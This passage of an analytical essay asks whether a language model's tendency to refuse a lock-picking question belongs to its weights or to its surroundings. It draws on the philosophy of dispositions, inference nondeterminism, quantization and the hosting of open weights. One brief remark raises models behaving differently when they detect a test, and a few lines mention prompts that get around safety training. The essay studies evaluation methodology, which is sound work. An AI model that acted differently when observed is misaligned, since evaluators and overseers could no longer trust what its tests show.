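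Few sciences have this advantage. The geneticist Lewontin pointed out in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) that nobody can test the same human genotype, or set of genes, in a variety of environments. Researchers can do this with plants and animals by cloning or inbreeding them, but he found that very few had.

### Stating the claim

"This model tends to refuse" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify what counts as refusing, under what conditions the model refuses, or what has the disposition, and tests that specify these differently can give opposite results. For the lock question, a testable claim might be that these weights produce a refusal at least eight times in ten when the network receives the question in the developer's chat template with no system prompt.

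The tester has to specify both the stimulus and the manifestation of the disposition. The stimulus is all the text that reaches the network, and the user's question may be only a small part of it. The manifestation can be either what the network produces or what the user receives, and the tester has to decide which, because the two can differ if the service has a filter. The tester should also write a rule for sorting replies before reading any, since some are hard to classify. For example, some replies to a question about picking a lock describe the tools but not how to use them.

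From here on, the bearer of a disposition is the weights file unless otherwise stated. A tester can identify the file by its checksum, a short string computed from its contents that would almost certainly change if a single bit did. The file does nothing without architecture code, so that code is one of the conditions.

### Changing one part at a time

The tester should first run two copies of the model in identical surroundings and compare their refusal counts to see how large a difference can arise by chance. If about half of the replies are refusals and each copy gives 100 replies, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so a gap of ten points could easily be chance. For a gap of five points to be twice the standard error, each copy has to give about 800 replies.

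Next, the tester changes one part of the model's surroundings and keeps everything else the same. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, list four things that researchers can vary when they study a language model: the weights or the fixed system instructions, the user's prompts, the available tools, and the context window, which holds the conversation so far. They group weights with system instructions because both stay the same during a conversation and help to shape it. A test of what belongs to the weights has to vary the two separately, since the instructions are outside the weights file.

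Suppose one copy refuses the lock question 90 percent of the time, and another copy, under a different system prompt, refuses it 40 percent of the time. The copies are duplicates, so they have the same intrinsic dispositions. The result refutes the claim that a model with these weights usually refuses the question whatever the system prompt, but it is consistent with the claim that the model usually refuses under the original prompt.

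If nothing is interfering with it, even one duplicate that behaves differently in the stated conditions can refute a claim. Agreement across very different surroundings is good evidence for a claim, but no number of agreeing duplicates can prove it, because the next change might make a difference. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, asks for similar evidence before anyone credits an AI system with lasting values. Zare argues that evaluators' approval of the system's replies is not enough, and that its dispositions must also remain stable when someone disturbs the system, when the situation is unfamiliar and when the incentives change.

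The tester then keeps the surroundings fixed and changes the weights. Without this step, a behavior that every copy shows might come from some part of the surroundings that was the same in every run. If a filter answers every message containing the word "lock" with an apology, all the copies will appear to refuse those messages, but so will any other model behind the same filter.

The replacement weights should differ from the originals in as few ways as possible. An unrelated model usually has its own tokenizer and template, so a better comparison is between weights saved just before and just after a round of safety training. If, in the same surroundings, the model explains how to pick a lock with the earlier weights and refuses with the later ones, then the change in the weights caused the refusal. This doesn't show that the model would refuse with the later weights in other surroundings.

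### What the wording settles

A one-kilogram bag of sugar weighs about 9.8 newtons on Earth and about 1.6 newtons on the Moon, so its weight is extrinsic. But wherever the bag is, it *would* weigh about 1.6 newtons in gravity as strong as the Moon's, because this conditional property depends only on its mass.

Claims about language models differ in the same way. Let R(w, s, c) be the proportion of refusals when weights *w* receive stimulus *s* in surroundings *c*. Now compare two claims about a particular copy *x* of the weights:

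- *x* refuses under configuration C: R(w, s, C) ≥ 0.8
- *x* refuses as deployed here: R(w, s, c(x)) ≥ 0.8

C is a fixed description and all copies share *w*, so the claim about C is true either of every copy, including one on a disk that nobody has ever run, or of none. c(x) stands for the actual surroundings of copy *x*, so one copy can refuse as deployed while its duplicate at another company doesn't. "Refuses under configuration C" can therefore be intrinsic to the weights, as mass is to an object, while "refuses as deployed here" is extrinsic, like an object's weight.

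Both kinds of claim are useful. A parent choosing an app for a child needs to know how the model behaves as deployed, while a company planning to build its own service needs to know how the weights would behave in the configurations it is considering. It is a mistake to test one claim and report the other, for example by trying the lock question on a single company's app and then reporting that refusal is a disposition of the weights.

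### When the claim becomes trivial

Any disposition counts as intrinsic if every outside factor is written into its conditions. Once C specifies every setting of the code, template, system prompt, sampling procedure, tools and filters, R(w, s, C) can depend only on *w*, so copies of the weights must agree. Passing the duplicate test is then uninformative, because the disposition could not have failed it.

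Suppose that C includes a filter that replaces every reply with an apology, and that the manifestation is what the user receives. The weights and all their duplicates then produce a refusal to the lock question under C, so the disposition is intrinsic by the definition. But a file of random numbers would produce the same refusal under C, so the claim, though true, gives no information about these weights in particular.

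A system prompt can have nearly the same effect. If C includes an instruction to answer every question with "I can't help with that", most chat models will refuse the lock question under C. This shows that they follow instructions, but little about whether they would refuse the question without that instruction. A model that ignored the instruction and explained how to pick the lock would be more informative.

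Changing the weights while keeping C fixed exposes both problems, because the refusals continue with other weights. A claim about particular weights is informative to the extent that other weights would behave differently in the same conditions. The tester should say which other weights they used for comparison, since almost any chat model looks distinctive compared with random weights, but far fewer do compared with other chat models.

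Another useful test is to remove conditions from C and see whether the behavior persists. If the weights produce refusals to the lock question under a hundred differently worded system prompts, the claim probably doesn't need to mention the prompt. If they do so only under one exact wording, the disposition to refuse under that wording may still be intrinsic, but it is of little use for predicting how the weights will behave for other users.

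### What could count as standard conditions

Most everyday claims about dispositions mention no configuration, and people understand them anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who says arsenic is poisonous normally means that it is poisonous to humans. Philosophers generally hold that a word like "fragile" also implicitly refers to standard conditions. The claim "This model refuses to explain lock picking" presumably does too, but the standard conditions for a language model are less obvious.

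We could define standard conditions as those in which nothing interferes. Handfield defines ideal conditions for a thing as the absence of finks and antidotes outside it, under the actual laws of nature. An antidote is what others call a mask. He concedes that this isn't a satisfying analysis, because we know little about finks and antidotes except that they make the conditional false. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* presents a dilemma. If we leave the standard conditions unspecified, the conditional has no definite truth value, but if we specify them, we risk relying on the disposition we wanted to explain. A developer could easily make this second mistake by announcing that its model refuses dangerous requests under normal conditions, and then calling every setup in which the model complies abnormal.

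Testers can avoid this circle by choosing the conditions before they see any results and describing them without mentioning refusals. They might use the developer's recommended settings, which are easy to reproduce, but the developer has an interest in recommending settings that make the model look good. They might instead run the weights with no system prompt. That is also a particular condition, though it may seem more neutral, and many users never encounter it.

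Friedman and Duede would test models under conditions taken from actual use. They treat conversation as a language model's environment, and support this with research on weakly electric fish. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its electric field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists first studied this response using signals that covered the whole fish. They had to watch the fish catch prey to learn that such broad signals are mainly for communication, while prey produce narrow ones. Scientists then experimented with narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Someone who asks a model only isolated questions may similarly miss dispositions that appear late in a long conversation. But a model has no single natural habitat as a wild fish does, because the same weights may run in a tutoring app, a coding tool and a companion chatbot within the same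 hour, and none of these is more natural than the others.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's theory doesn't require a single standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way in certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the specific cases that meet those conditions. A packed glass is disposed to break when struck because it would break in enough of the possible cases where it is struck, including many where it isn't packed. The theory suits language models because their replies vary by chance, and it explains what it means for one model to be *more* disposed to refuse than another.

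The difficulty is deciding how much each case should count. The encyclopedia raises this problem for infinite sets of possible cases, but it also arises for short lists. Suppose ten services run the same weights. Nine of them refuse the lock question 10 percent of the time, and the tenth, which has 90 percent of the users, refuses it 80 percent of the time. The average refusal rate is 17 percent if each service counts equally and 73 percent if each user counts equally, and neither figure is the refusal rate of the weights themselves.

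The choice of conditions therefore depends on the purpose of the test. Someone comparing products may want the average over users, while someone worried about burglars may want to know whether any easily found prompt gets an explanation out of the weights. The word "refuses" doesn't specify either purpose, so the tester has to state the conditions and give a reason for choosing them.

### Masks and finks

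A disposition sometimes doesn't show even when the right stimulus occurs. Packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking when it is struck, and an antidote can keep a poison from causing harm. Bird calls all such masks "antidotes", and *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) retells one of his examples. A pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction, but if its radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism lets boron rods into the pile to absorb the radiation. The pile needs the rods because it still has the disposition.

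An output filter can mask a model's disposition to give users an explanation. A tester who can read the network's output directly, or switch off the filter, can easily detect the masking.

It may not matter much whether we call the filter a mask. Lewis suggests in *Finkish Dispositions* that the question may only be about "styles of book-keeping". We can say that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it and that an antidote masks this disposition, or we can say that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote. Lewis doubts that the first description gains us much, because people who use it will still want to say that the poison also has the second, more carefully described disposition. A test report can avoid the word "mask" by stating what the network produces and what the filter then does with it.

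But it matters whether the interference comes from outside the bearer. The uranium is disposed to a runaway reaction, but a reactor that includes working safety rods is not. Handfield holds that a mask inside a thing removes the disposition, just as a built-in fink does. He imagines a soldier without armor who has taken growth hormones so powerful that he would heal from any wound before it endangered his life. Handfield concludes that the soldier is no longer vulnerable, not that his vulnerability is masked. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) uses a similar argument against the idea that people who make mistakes are disposed to follow a rule correctly but have other dispositions that mask this one. It objects that some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person.

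This objection also counts against the idea that safety training puts a mask on a model that is "really" disposed to explain anything. Safety training changes the weights, and those changes are as permanent as everything else in them. If Handfield is right, weights that produce a refusal to the lock question because of their training aren't disposed to explain it in those conditions, though they may be disposed to explain it under a prompt that gets around the training. His critics, who accept masks inside the bearer, could say the disposition to explain is still there but masked. The two sides would still make the same predictions about which prompts get an explanation.

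A fink interferes by changing the thing that has the disposition, as the sorcerer would change his glass. For a language model, a fink could be a service that checks each message and, if the message is about locks, loads replacement weights before the network reads it. The original weights are disposed to explain how to pick the lock, but they are no longer in use when the network reads the question.

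A tester can detect a fink that replaces a model's weights when a question arrives by comparing the weights in memory before and after. They will differ if there is a fink and match if there is only a mask. The tester can also block the replacement and see how the original weights respond. Under Lewis's reformed analysis, a thing's disposition depends on what it would do if it kept its causal basis long enough to respond, and blocking the replacement creates that condition. If the service instead sends the question to a different model, no fink acts on the original weights, because they never receive the question.

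Friedman and Duede mention a harder problem: a system may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. If the weights produce this difference, they have one disposition when the text looks like a test and another when it doesn't, with no outside mask or fink involved. The tester then has to vary the signs of a test like any other part of the surroundings.

### When a behavior disappears

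Suppose a service used to explain how to pick a lock and no longer does. If the operator has permanently installed new weights, the new weights may lack the old disposition. If the stored weights have not changed, the following table helps to identify what happened.

| What happened | What the tester finds | Example | Do the weights have the disposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something masks the disposition | The weights stay the same during the test, and the behavior returns when the tester removes whatever blocks it | A new output filter replaces explanations with apologies | Yes |
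| A fink removes the disposition | The weights in use change when the question arrives, and the behavior returns when the tester prevents the change | The service loads replacement weights for messages about locks | Yes, until the question arrives |
| The surroundings changed, and the disposition depended on them | Copies still explain in the old surroundings, but the claim was about the present ones | The operator adds a system prompt that forbids security advice | Not any more, although they would still explain under the old prompt |
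| The disposition was never present | Copies don't explain even in the old conditions, once the tester takes out the part that supplied the explanation | The service used to paste in a stock article about locks | No, and they never did |

Whether an event counts as a mask or a change of surroundings depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a new filter blocks a model's explanations. The model is still disposed to give users explanations when nothing interferes, and the filter only masks that disposition. But if the claim was that customers of this service get explanations, the filter has made it false, just as air defenses can make a city no longer vulnerable. The tester should therefore identify the claim before using the table.

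Philosophers would call the stock article a mimicker, because it makes the weights appear to have a disposition they lack. Chance can have a similar effect. If weights that explain once in fifty tries happened to explain on the first, a tester who stopped there would conclude that they were disposed to explain, and would later think the disposition had disappeared.

Outsiders who can only send messages to a service can report that the behavior has disappeared and when it did, but they usually need access to the service's components to find out which row of the table applies.

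### Why a share of the variance doesn't measure intrinsicness

Researchers who vary both the weights and the surroundings often report what share of the variation in behavior each accounts for. It is tempting to read the weights' share as the degree to which the behavior is intrinsic to them, but an invented example shows that this is wrong. Two sets of weights, A and B, receive the same requests under two system prompts and refuse at these rates:

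| | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 90% | 40% |
| Weights B | 60% | 10% |

The four rates average 50. A averages 65 and B averages 35, each 15 points from the overall average, so the weights contribute a variance of 15² = 225. The prompts average 75 and 25, so they contribute 25² = 625. The weights therefore account for 26 percent of the total variance of 850, and the prompts for 74 percent. No variance is left over because the effects add together. A refuses 30 points more often than B under either prompt, and the strict prompt adds 50 points for either set of weights.

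Now suppose that B refuses 60 percent of the time under the permissive prompt too, instead of 10 percent. The overall average rises to 62.5. A averages 65 and B averages 60, so the weights contribute a variance of 2.5² = 6.25. The prompts average 75 and 50, so they contribute 12.5² = 156.25. The remaining 156.25 is an interaction, because the effect of the prompt now depends on the weights. The shares are 2 percent for the weights, 49 percent for the prompts and 49 percent for their interaction.

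A is the same file in both versions of the example, and it refuses at the same rates under the same prompts. The weights' share fell from 26 percent to 2 percent because B changed, so it can't measure how far A's tendency to refuse is intrinsic to A. The 2 percent figure also doesn't mean that the choice of weights is unimportant. A now refuses 30 points more than B under the strict prompt and 20 points less under the permissive one, and these differences largely cancel out in the averages.

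The example also shows that changing one part at a time is not enough. A tester who measures A under the strict prompt, then with only the prompt changed, and then with only the weights changed will get rates of 90, 40 and 60 in both versions. To tell the versions apart, the tester has to change both parts together.

Lewontin made a similar argument about genes and environments when he criticized people for using a trait's heritability, the share of its variation associated with genetic differences, to judge how much a change of environment could alter it. If two men each lay bricks, we can compare their contributions to a wall by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin observed, it would be absurd to divide the credit by comparing volumes of mortar and brick. A language model's reply is like the second wall because both the weights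 and an input are needed to produce it.

Lewontin explained that the analysis of variance avoids the absurdity by replacing the question of what produces a trait with the question of what is associated with differences from the average in a particular population. The answer therefore depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains, and in what proportions. The same is true of the original table of refusal rates. If nine-tenths of the requests arrive under the strict prompt, the variance associated with the prompts drops from 625 to 225, and the weights and the prompts account for half each, although no refusal rate has changed. If a tester uses only copies of A, the weights account for none of the variance. Yet every copy is still disposed to refuse 90 percent of requests under the strict prompt, and that disposition can be fully intrinsic to the weights.

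Lewontin allowed one exception, for cases where genetic and environmental effects add together. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so it doesn't matter which environments the population contains. In the original table, the 30-point difference between A and B holds for any mixture of the two prompts, though the shares still change with the mixture. But Lewontin warned that a small interaction within a narrow range of conditions is poor evidence that effects add outside that range.

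He also warned that removing one source of variation can increase the total. In the version with the large interaction, switching every service to A would stop the weights from varying but raise the total variance from about 319 to 625, because A is the model that responds to the prompt.

Lewontin thought geneticists needed the norm of reaction, a table of what each genotype does in each environment. His example used data on how well fruit fly larvae with different versions of a chromosome survive at three temperatures. A few versions did badly at all three, but most did better at some temperatures than others, and their ranking often changed with the temperature. For language models, the table has a row for each set of weights and a column for each configuration. If the rate of a behavior changes a lot across a row, a claim about those weights needs to include the configuration, but it may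 not need to if the rate hardly changes.

Northcott later extended Lewontin's criticism and concluded that the analysis of variance is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *Supplementary Electronic Materials for Heritability and Heterogeneity*, objects that Lewontin's own examples don't clearly separate effects from the measurable factors behind them. A researcher can know that a crop does better in one place than another without knowing what about the place matters. Similarly, the strict prompt may differ from the permissive one in length, tone and rules, and the table can't show which of these adds the 50 points.

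Comparing services that are already in use can also make an effect of prompts look like an effect of weights. In an example from Lewontin, genes affect skin color and employers turn people away because of it, so those people earn less. An analysis of variance would then find that economic success is heritable. Similarly, if operators distrusted A and gave it stricter prompts than B, A would refuse more often in use. The difference would seem to come from A's weights, even if A and B refused equally often under the same prompt. A tester can avoid this mistake by running both sets of weights under both prompts.

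## Architecture code, numerical precision and hardware

A weights file doesn't include the architecture code that calculates with its numbers, and different code can produce the opposite behavior from the same file.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a tiny network is given the lock question and must output either token A, which begins an explanation, or token B, which begins an apology. Its earlier layers have produced the intermediate results, or hidden values, 2 and −3. For the last step, the weights file holds the pair (1, 0) for A and the pair (0, −1) for B. The code computes each token's score by multiplying the hidden values by the corresponding numbers in that token's pair and adding the results.

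Many networks first set negative hidden values to zero. The hidden values are then 2 and 0, and the scores are:

A: (1 × 2) + (0 × 0) = 2

B: (0 × 2) + (−1 × 0) = 0

A wins, with a probability of 88 percent. If the code leaves out that step, the hidden values stay at 2 and −3:

A: (1 × 2) + (0 × −3) = 2

B: (0 × 2) + (−1 × −3) = 3

B is now more likely, with a probability of 73 percent. The file is identical in both cases, and its four numbers do not show which program is correct.

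The step that sets negative values to zero is an activation function, a fixed rule that the code applies to hidden values between multiplications. Real networks depend on several other choices in the code. The position encoding represents the order of the tokens, often by rotating some of the hidden values through an angle set by a formula. The attention pattern determines whether each token can draw on all the earlier tokens or only the most recent ones. Some models also have layers with many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, the weights determine a score for each expert, and the code runs only the few with the highest scores. Lemley and Cooper note that this routing may depend on various factors, which can make a deployed model's replies vary.

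The toy network is unrealistic in that both programs produce a sensible answer. A large network trained with one activation function would probably produce gibberish if run with a very different one, so the wrong code is more likely to destroy a disposition than to reverse it.

### Is the code like a law of nature?

Someone who thinks that dispositions belong to the weights alone can reply that even a glass breaks because of both its structure and the laws of nature. David Lewis compares duplicates only under the same laws. *Finkish Dispositions* adds that if the laws could have been different, so could the properties that serve as causal bases for fragility. Architecture code seems to play a similar role for weights, since the pair (0, −1) helps to cause an apology under one program but not the other. Perhaps we should then compare duplicate files only under the same code, and call their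 dispositions intrinsic if the duplicates share them.

This analogy is weak because code is local and replaceable. An engineer can run two copies of the toy network on the same desk with different programs and swap the programs a minute later, whereas two glasses on the same shelf must be under the same laws of nature. The code is also stored on a disk and subject to the same physical laws as the weights. It is much more like the lock on Shoemaker's front door, which a locksmith can change without touching the key.

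We can hold fixed whatever we like when we compare duplicates, but that includes the system prompt as well as the code, so the comparison with laws gives no reason to treat the two differently. It is simpler to include the code in the conditions of the claim and say that these weights favor an explanation *when run with the zeroing step*. That claim is intrinsic to the weights, and it is informative because other weights would favor an apology under the same program. We can also count the code as part of the disposition's bearer, and neither option requires the code to resemble a law.

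### Do the weights have a proper code?

Another reply in defense of attributing dispositions to the weights is that developers trained them to run with one particular code, so that code is their proper condition. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the output, which depends on the code. If the toy network always had the zeroing step during training, the −1 in B's pair was never multiplied by a negative value, so it could never raise B's score. On this view, running the weights without that step is like judging a singer by a record played at the wrong speed, even though the sounds do come from the groove.

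This reply gives a reason to treat code differently from a system prompt, since training usually fits weights to one architecture but to many different prompts. It also matches how engineers talk. When a program leaves out a step, they say it has a bug rather than that the model has a new disposition.

But the training history is not in the file. If a random number generator produced the toy network's four numbers by chance, they would duplicate the trained ones, although nobody had trained them for either program. If the disposition to explain requires the right history, only the trained file has it, so the disposition is extrinsic. The defender's best answer is probably that both files are disposed to explain when run with the zeroing step and to apologize when run without it, and that the history only determines which of these dispositions matters to people. This keeps the dispositions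 intrinsic, but the defender has to concede that the numbers alone don't determine which code is proper.

Handfield defines ideal conditions as those with no outside finks or antidotes, but this definition doesn't select it either. A tester can remove a filter and still have a working network, but can't test the network without the code.

A model also rarely runs on just one program. Developers often train it with one set of programs and serve it with faster ones that round numbers differently. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that this mismatch can matter even during training. In one experiment, a model generated answers with one program and learned from them with another. Its performance collapsed partway through training unless the team corrected for the difference or made the two programs agree exactly. The proper condition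 therefore has to be a group of programs that carry out the same mathematics closely enough, and we need to know how close is enough.

### Why the same request can get different replies

Computers keep only a limited number of digits for most numbers. In a three-digit example from Thinking Machines, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. This rounding means that the order of a calculation can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

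A language model adds up thousands of numbers at every step, and the order often depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, in a batch. A small program called a kernel runs each operation on a chip with many cores. With a large batch, the kernel can give each core whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so a fast kernel may split each sum between several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of addition, which changes the total very slightly. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though none of their text enters the calculation.

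Thinking Machines repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time, so the variation did not come from cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. A server would give the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests, but an individual user cannot predict what the other requests will be.

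To measure the effect, the team gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large version of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with the temperature set to zero so that the system always picked the most probable token. The runs gave 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". When the team switched to kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These kernels were slower, and in a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of them took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

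These weights therefore have no intrinsic disposition to produce the same exact text at temperature zero under all server conditions. Even the weights and the architecture code together don't determine the text. But Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference between the completions reflected little difference in what the model was disposed to tell people about Feynman.

The number of other requests in a batch doesn't affect the output in any regular way. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which a smaller Qwen3 model received one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, its output differed from the output for the prompt alone starting at the 58th token, but in batches of 32 and 128 it was the same.

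Earlier requests can also change a model's output. Many servers store the intermediate results for text they have processed and reuse them when the same text comes back. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports an experiment on this caching with 80 multi-step tasks that required tools. The researchers sent one request at a time, so batching did not affect the results. With reuse switched off, repeated runs produced identical tokens and probabilities. When reuse was on, the output of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model differed from the recomputed output in 37 percent of tasks. Restoring the cache to its earlier state reproduced the output exactly, so the differences came from the server's state, which isn't part of the request and which users normally can't see.

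### Near-ties and real changes

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that rounding changes the chosen token only when the leading scores are very close. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models at temperature zero on the same hardware in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 keeps fewer digits but covers a wider range. Between 49 and 100 percent of the outputs differed, depending on the model and the test. For one small model, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001 where the outputs split and about 5.9 in matched cases where they agreed. About half of the splits were exact ties in BF16.

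Many of the differences had little practical effect. On a programming test, one Qwen model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26 percent of the problems, but its two programs both passed or both failed for 98 percent of them. The same model was less stable on school mathematics, where 19 percent of its answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Suppose A and B are nearly tied for the lock question. At temperature zero, the service might explain how to pick the lock when traffic is heavy and refuse when it is light, because picking the most probable token turns a tiny difference in probability into a completely different reply. The weights, with this code and this prompt, give the two replies almost equal probability whether traffic is heavy or light, so it would be misleading to say that the model's disposition changes with the traffic.

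It therefore helps to compare the probabilities themselves. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the probabilities that two versions of a system give to token *i*, the total variation between them is

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions assign to any set of next tokens. If rounding moves token A from 50.1 to 49.9 percent and token B from 49.9 to 50.1 percent, the preferred token changes but TV is only 0.002. TV between the toy network with the zeroing step and the same network without it is 0.61.

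Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models with the originals. The share of positions at which the top token changed was close to the average TV, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average TV of 0.05 therefore typically means that the top token changes at about one position in twenty. Felicio gave both versions the same preceding text at every position, so these figures exclude any later changes that a changed token can cause.

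This effect can be large in long replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 percent across the combinations, and changing the setup could change reply length by up to 9,000 tokens. In FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, accuracy hardly varied.

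Even a variation of that size does not necessarily mean that the disposition has changed. If the scores scatter around the same average, the rounding is acting much like chance, and the model's tendency to get such problems right is the same on every setup. If one setup makes the model perform worse or refuse more often, over many prompts and repeated runs, then that system has a different disposition. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, caching made some mathematics answers right and others wrong, with no detectable net change in accuracy, so the variation looks like scatter.

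### Three faults in Claude's servers

Bugs can change a service's behavior much more than rounding normally does. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs that worsened replies from its model Claude in August and early September. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimizations, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic attributed the problems to infrastructure alone.

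The first fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some users had many misrouted, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

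Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' platforms. It affected 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock at its peak, and less than 0.0004 percent of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. By September 16 it had extended the fix to its own platforms and Vertex AI, but the rollout on Bedrock was still in progress.

The second fault came from a configuration error made on August 25 on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. A user who wrote in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic did not report what share of traffic was affected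 by this fault or the next.

The third fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the top token at temperature zero. The servers calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the calculation then gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token could be dropped. Anthropic added a workaround.

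In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround. This exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Even switching on debugging tools could change whether the errors appeared. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It later did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the bug on that model. It then switched to an exact method.

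The third fault is a clear case of a mask, because the network still gave the right token the highest probability and the software then dropped it. The second fault is closer to a mimicker, since it made Claude look disposed to put Thai words into English replies. The routing error is harder to classify, because the postmortem doesn't state whether the servers for the longer context window held the same weights as the others. In all three cases, a user who concluded that Claude had become careless would have been right about the deployed system but probably wrong about the weights.

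Anthropic's own tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The company therefore planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

### The same open weights at different hosts

When a model's weights are public, anyone can compare the companies that serve it. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a test in which the firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a mathematics competition 32 times at each host. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3 percent, while Microsoft's Azure had 80 percent and CompactifAI 36.7 percent. Azure was running old software that ignored the setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so every request got medium effort instead of high. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure's score rose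 to 93.3 percent. CompactifAI sells highly compressed versions of models, so its low score probably reflects different weights.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts of its weights. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the early complaints to misuse of sampling settings, but subtler differences remained. Moonshot has released a set of tests for hosts, including long mathematics problems that can expose caching bugs and compression damage that short tests miss.

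Researchers can control more of the conditions by running the weights themselves. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (*The Silent Hyperparameter*, 2026) ran five models on five inference engines (the programs that load weights and generate text) and compared each engine with a standard reference program. They used the same chip, the same 16-bit precision and a temperature of zero, and sent one request at a time. The largest gap was for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on school mathematics. The model scored 78.5 percent on the reference program and between 78.2 and 78.3 percent on three of the engines, but 73.5 percent on LMDeploy and 61.9 percent on Ollama. On Ollama, 27 percent of its answers differed from those on the reference program.

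Ollama is built on llama.cpp, one of the three engines that nearly matched the reference, so ordinary rounding is unlikely to explain most of Ollama's gap. Pape and colleagues trace some of the differences between engines to default settings that adjust the scores before the engine picks a token, and others to caching and custom kernels. The share of adversarial prompts that succeeded against the same reasoning model also varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

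Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, found that the effect of the inference engine depends on the model. They compared the engine vLLM with a reference program using identical weights. Two small models, from Meta and Google, scored almost the same on both, but a small Qwen model's scores differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures. The team attributes the Qwen result to vLLM's kernels because it had ruled out the other causes it knew of, but an unnoticed difference in settings remains possible. Across the whole study, which included other engines, the differences were larger on factual questions than on tests of social bias.

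Outsiders can detect some of these differences without access to a host's servers. *DiFR* (2025) describes an audit that sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the hosts varied substantially in how far their outputs departed from a trusted copy's. A departure shows that a host's setup differs from the advertised one, but not that its replies are worse. In one comparison in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), a statistical test always detected a difference between a host and a local copy because of a missing space at the start of each reply.

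### Fewer bits per weight

Hosts often save memory and money through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Unlike running the same file on other hardware, quantization changes the stored numbers, so the quantized file isn't a duplicate of the original. The two can therefore behave differently even if all of the original's dispositions are intrinsic.

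Mild quantization usually changes few of a model's token choices, but extreme quantization can change nearly all of them. In Felicio's experiments, copies with 2 bits per weight preferred a different token from the original at 94 to 100 percent of positions. Behavior can change even when a test score doesn't. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) points out that two versions can both score 75 percent while getting different questions right.

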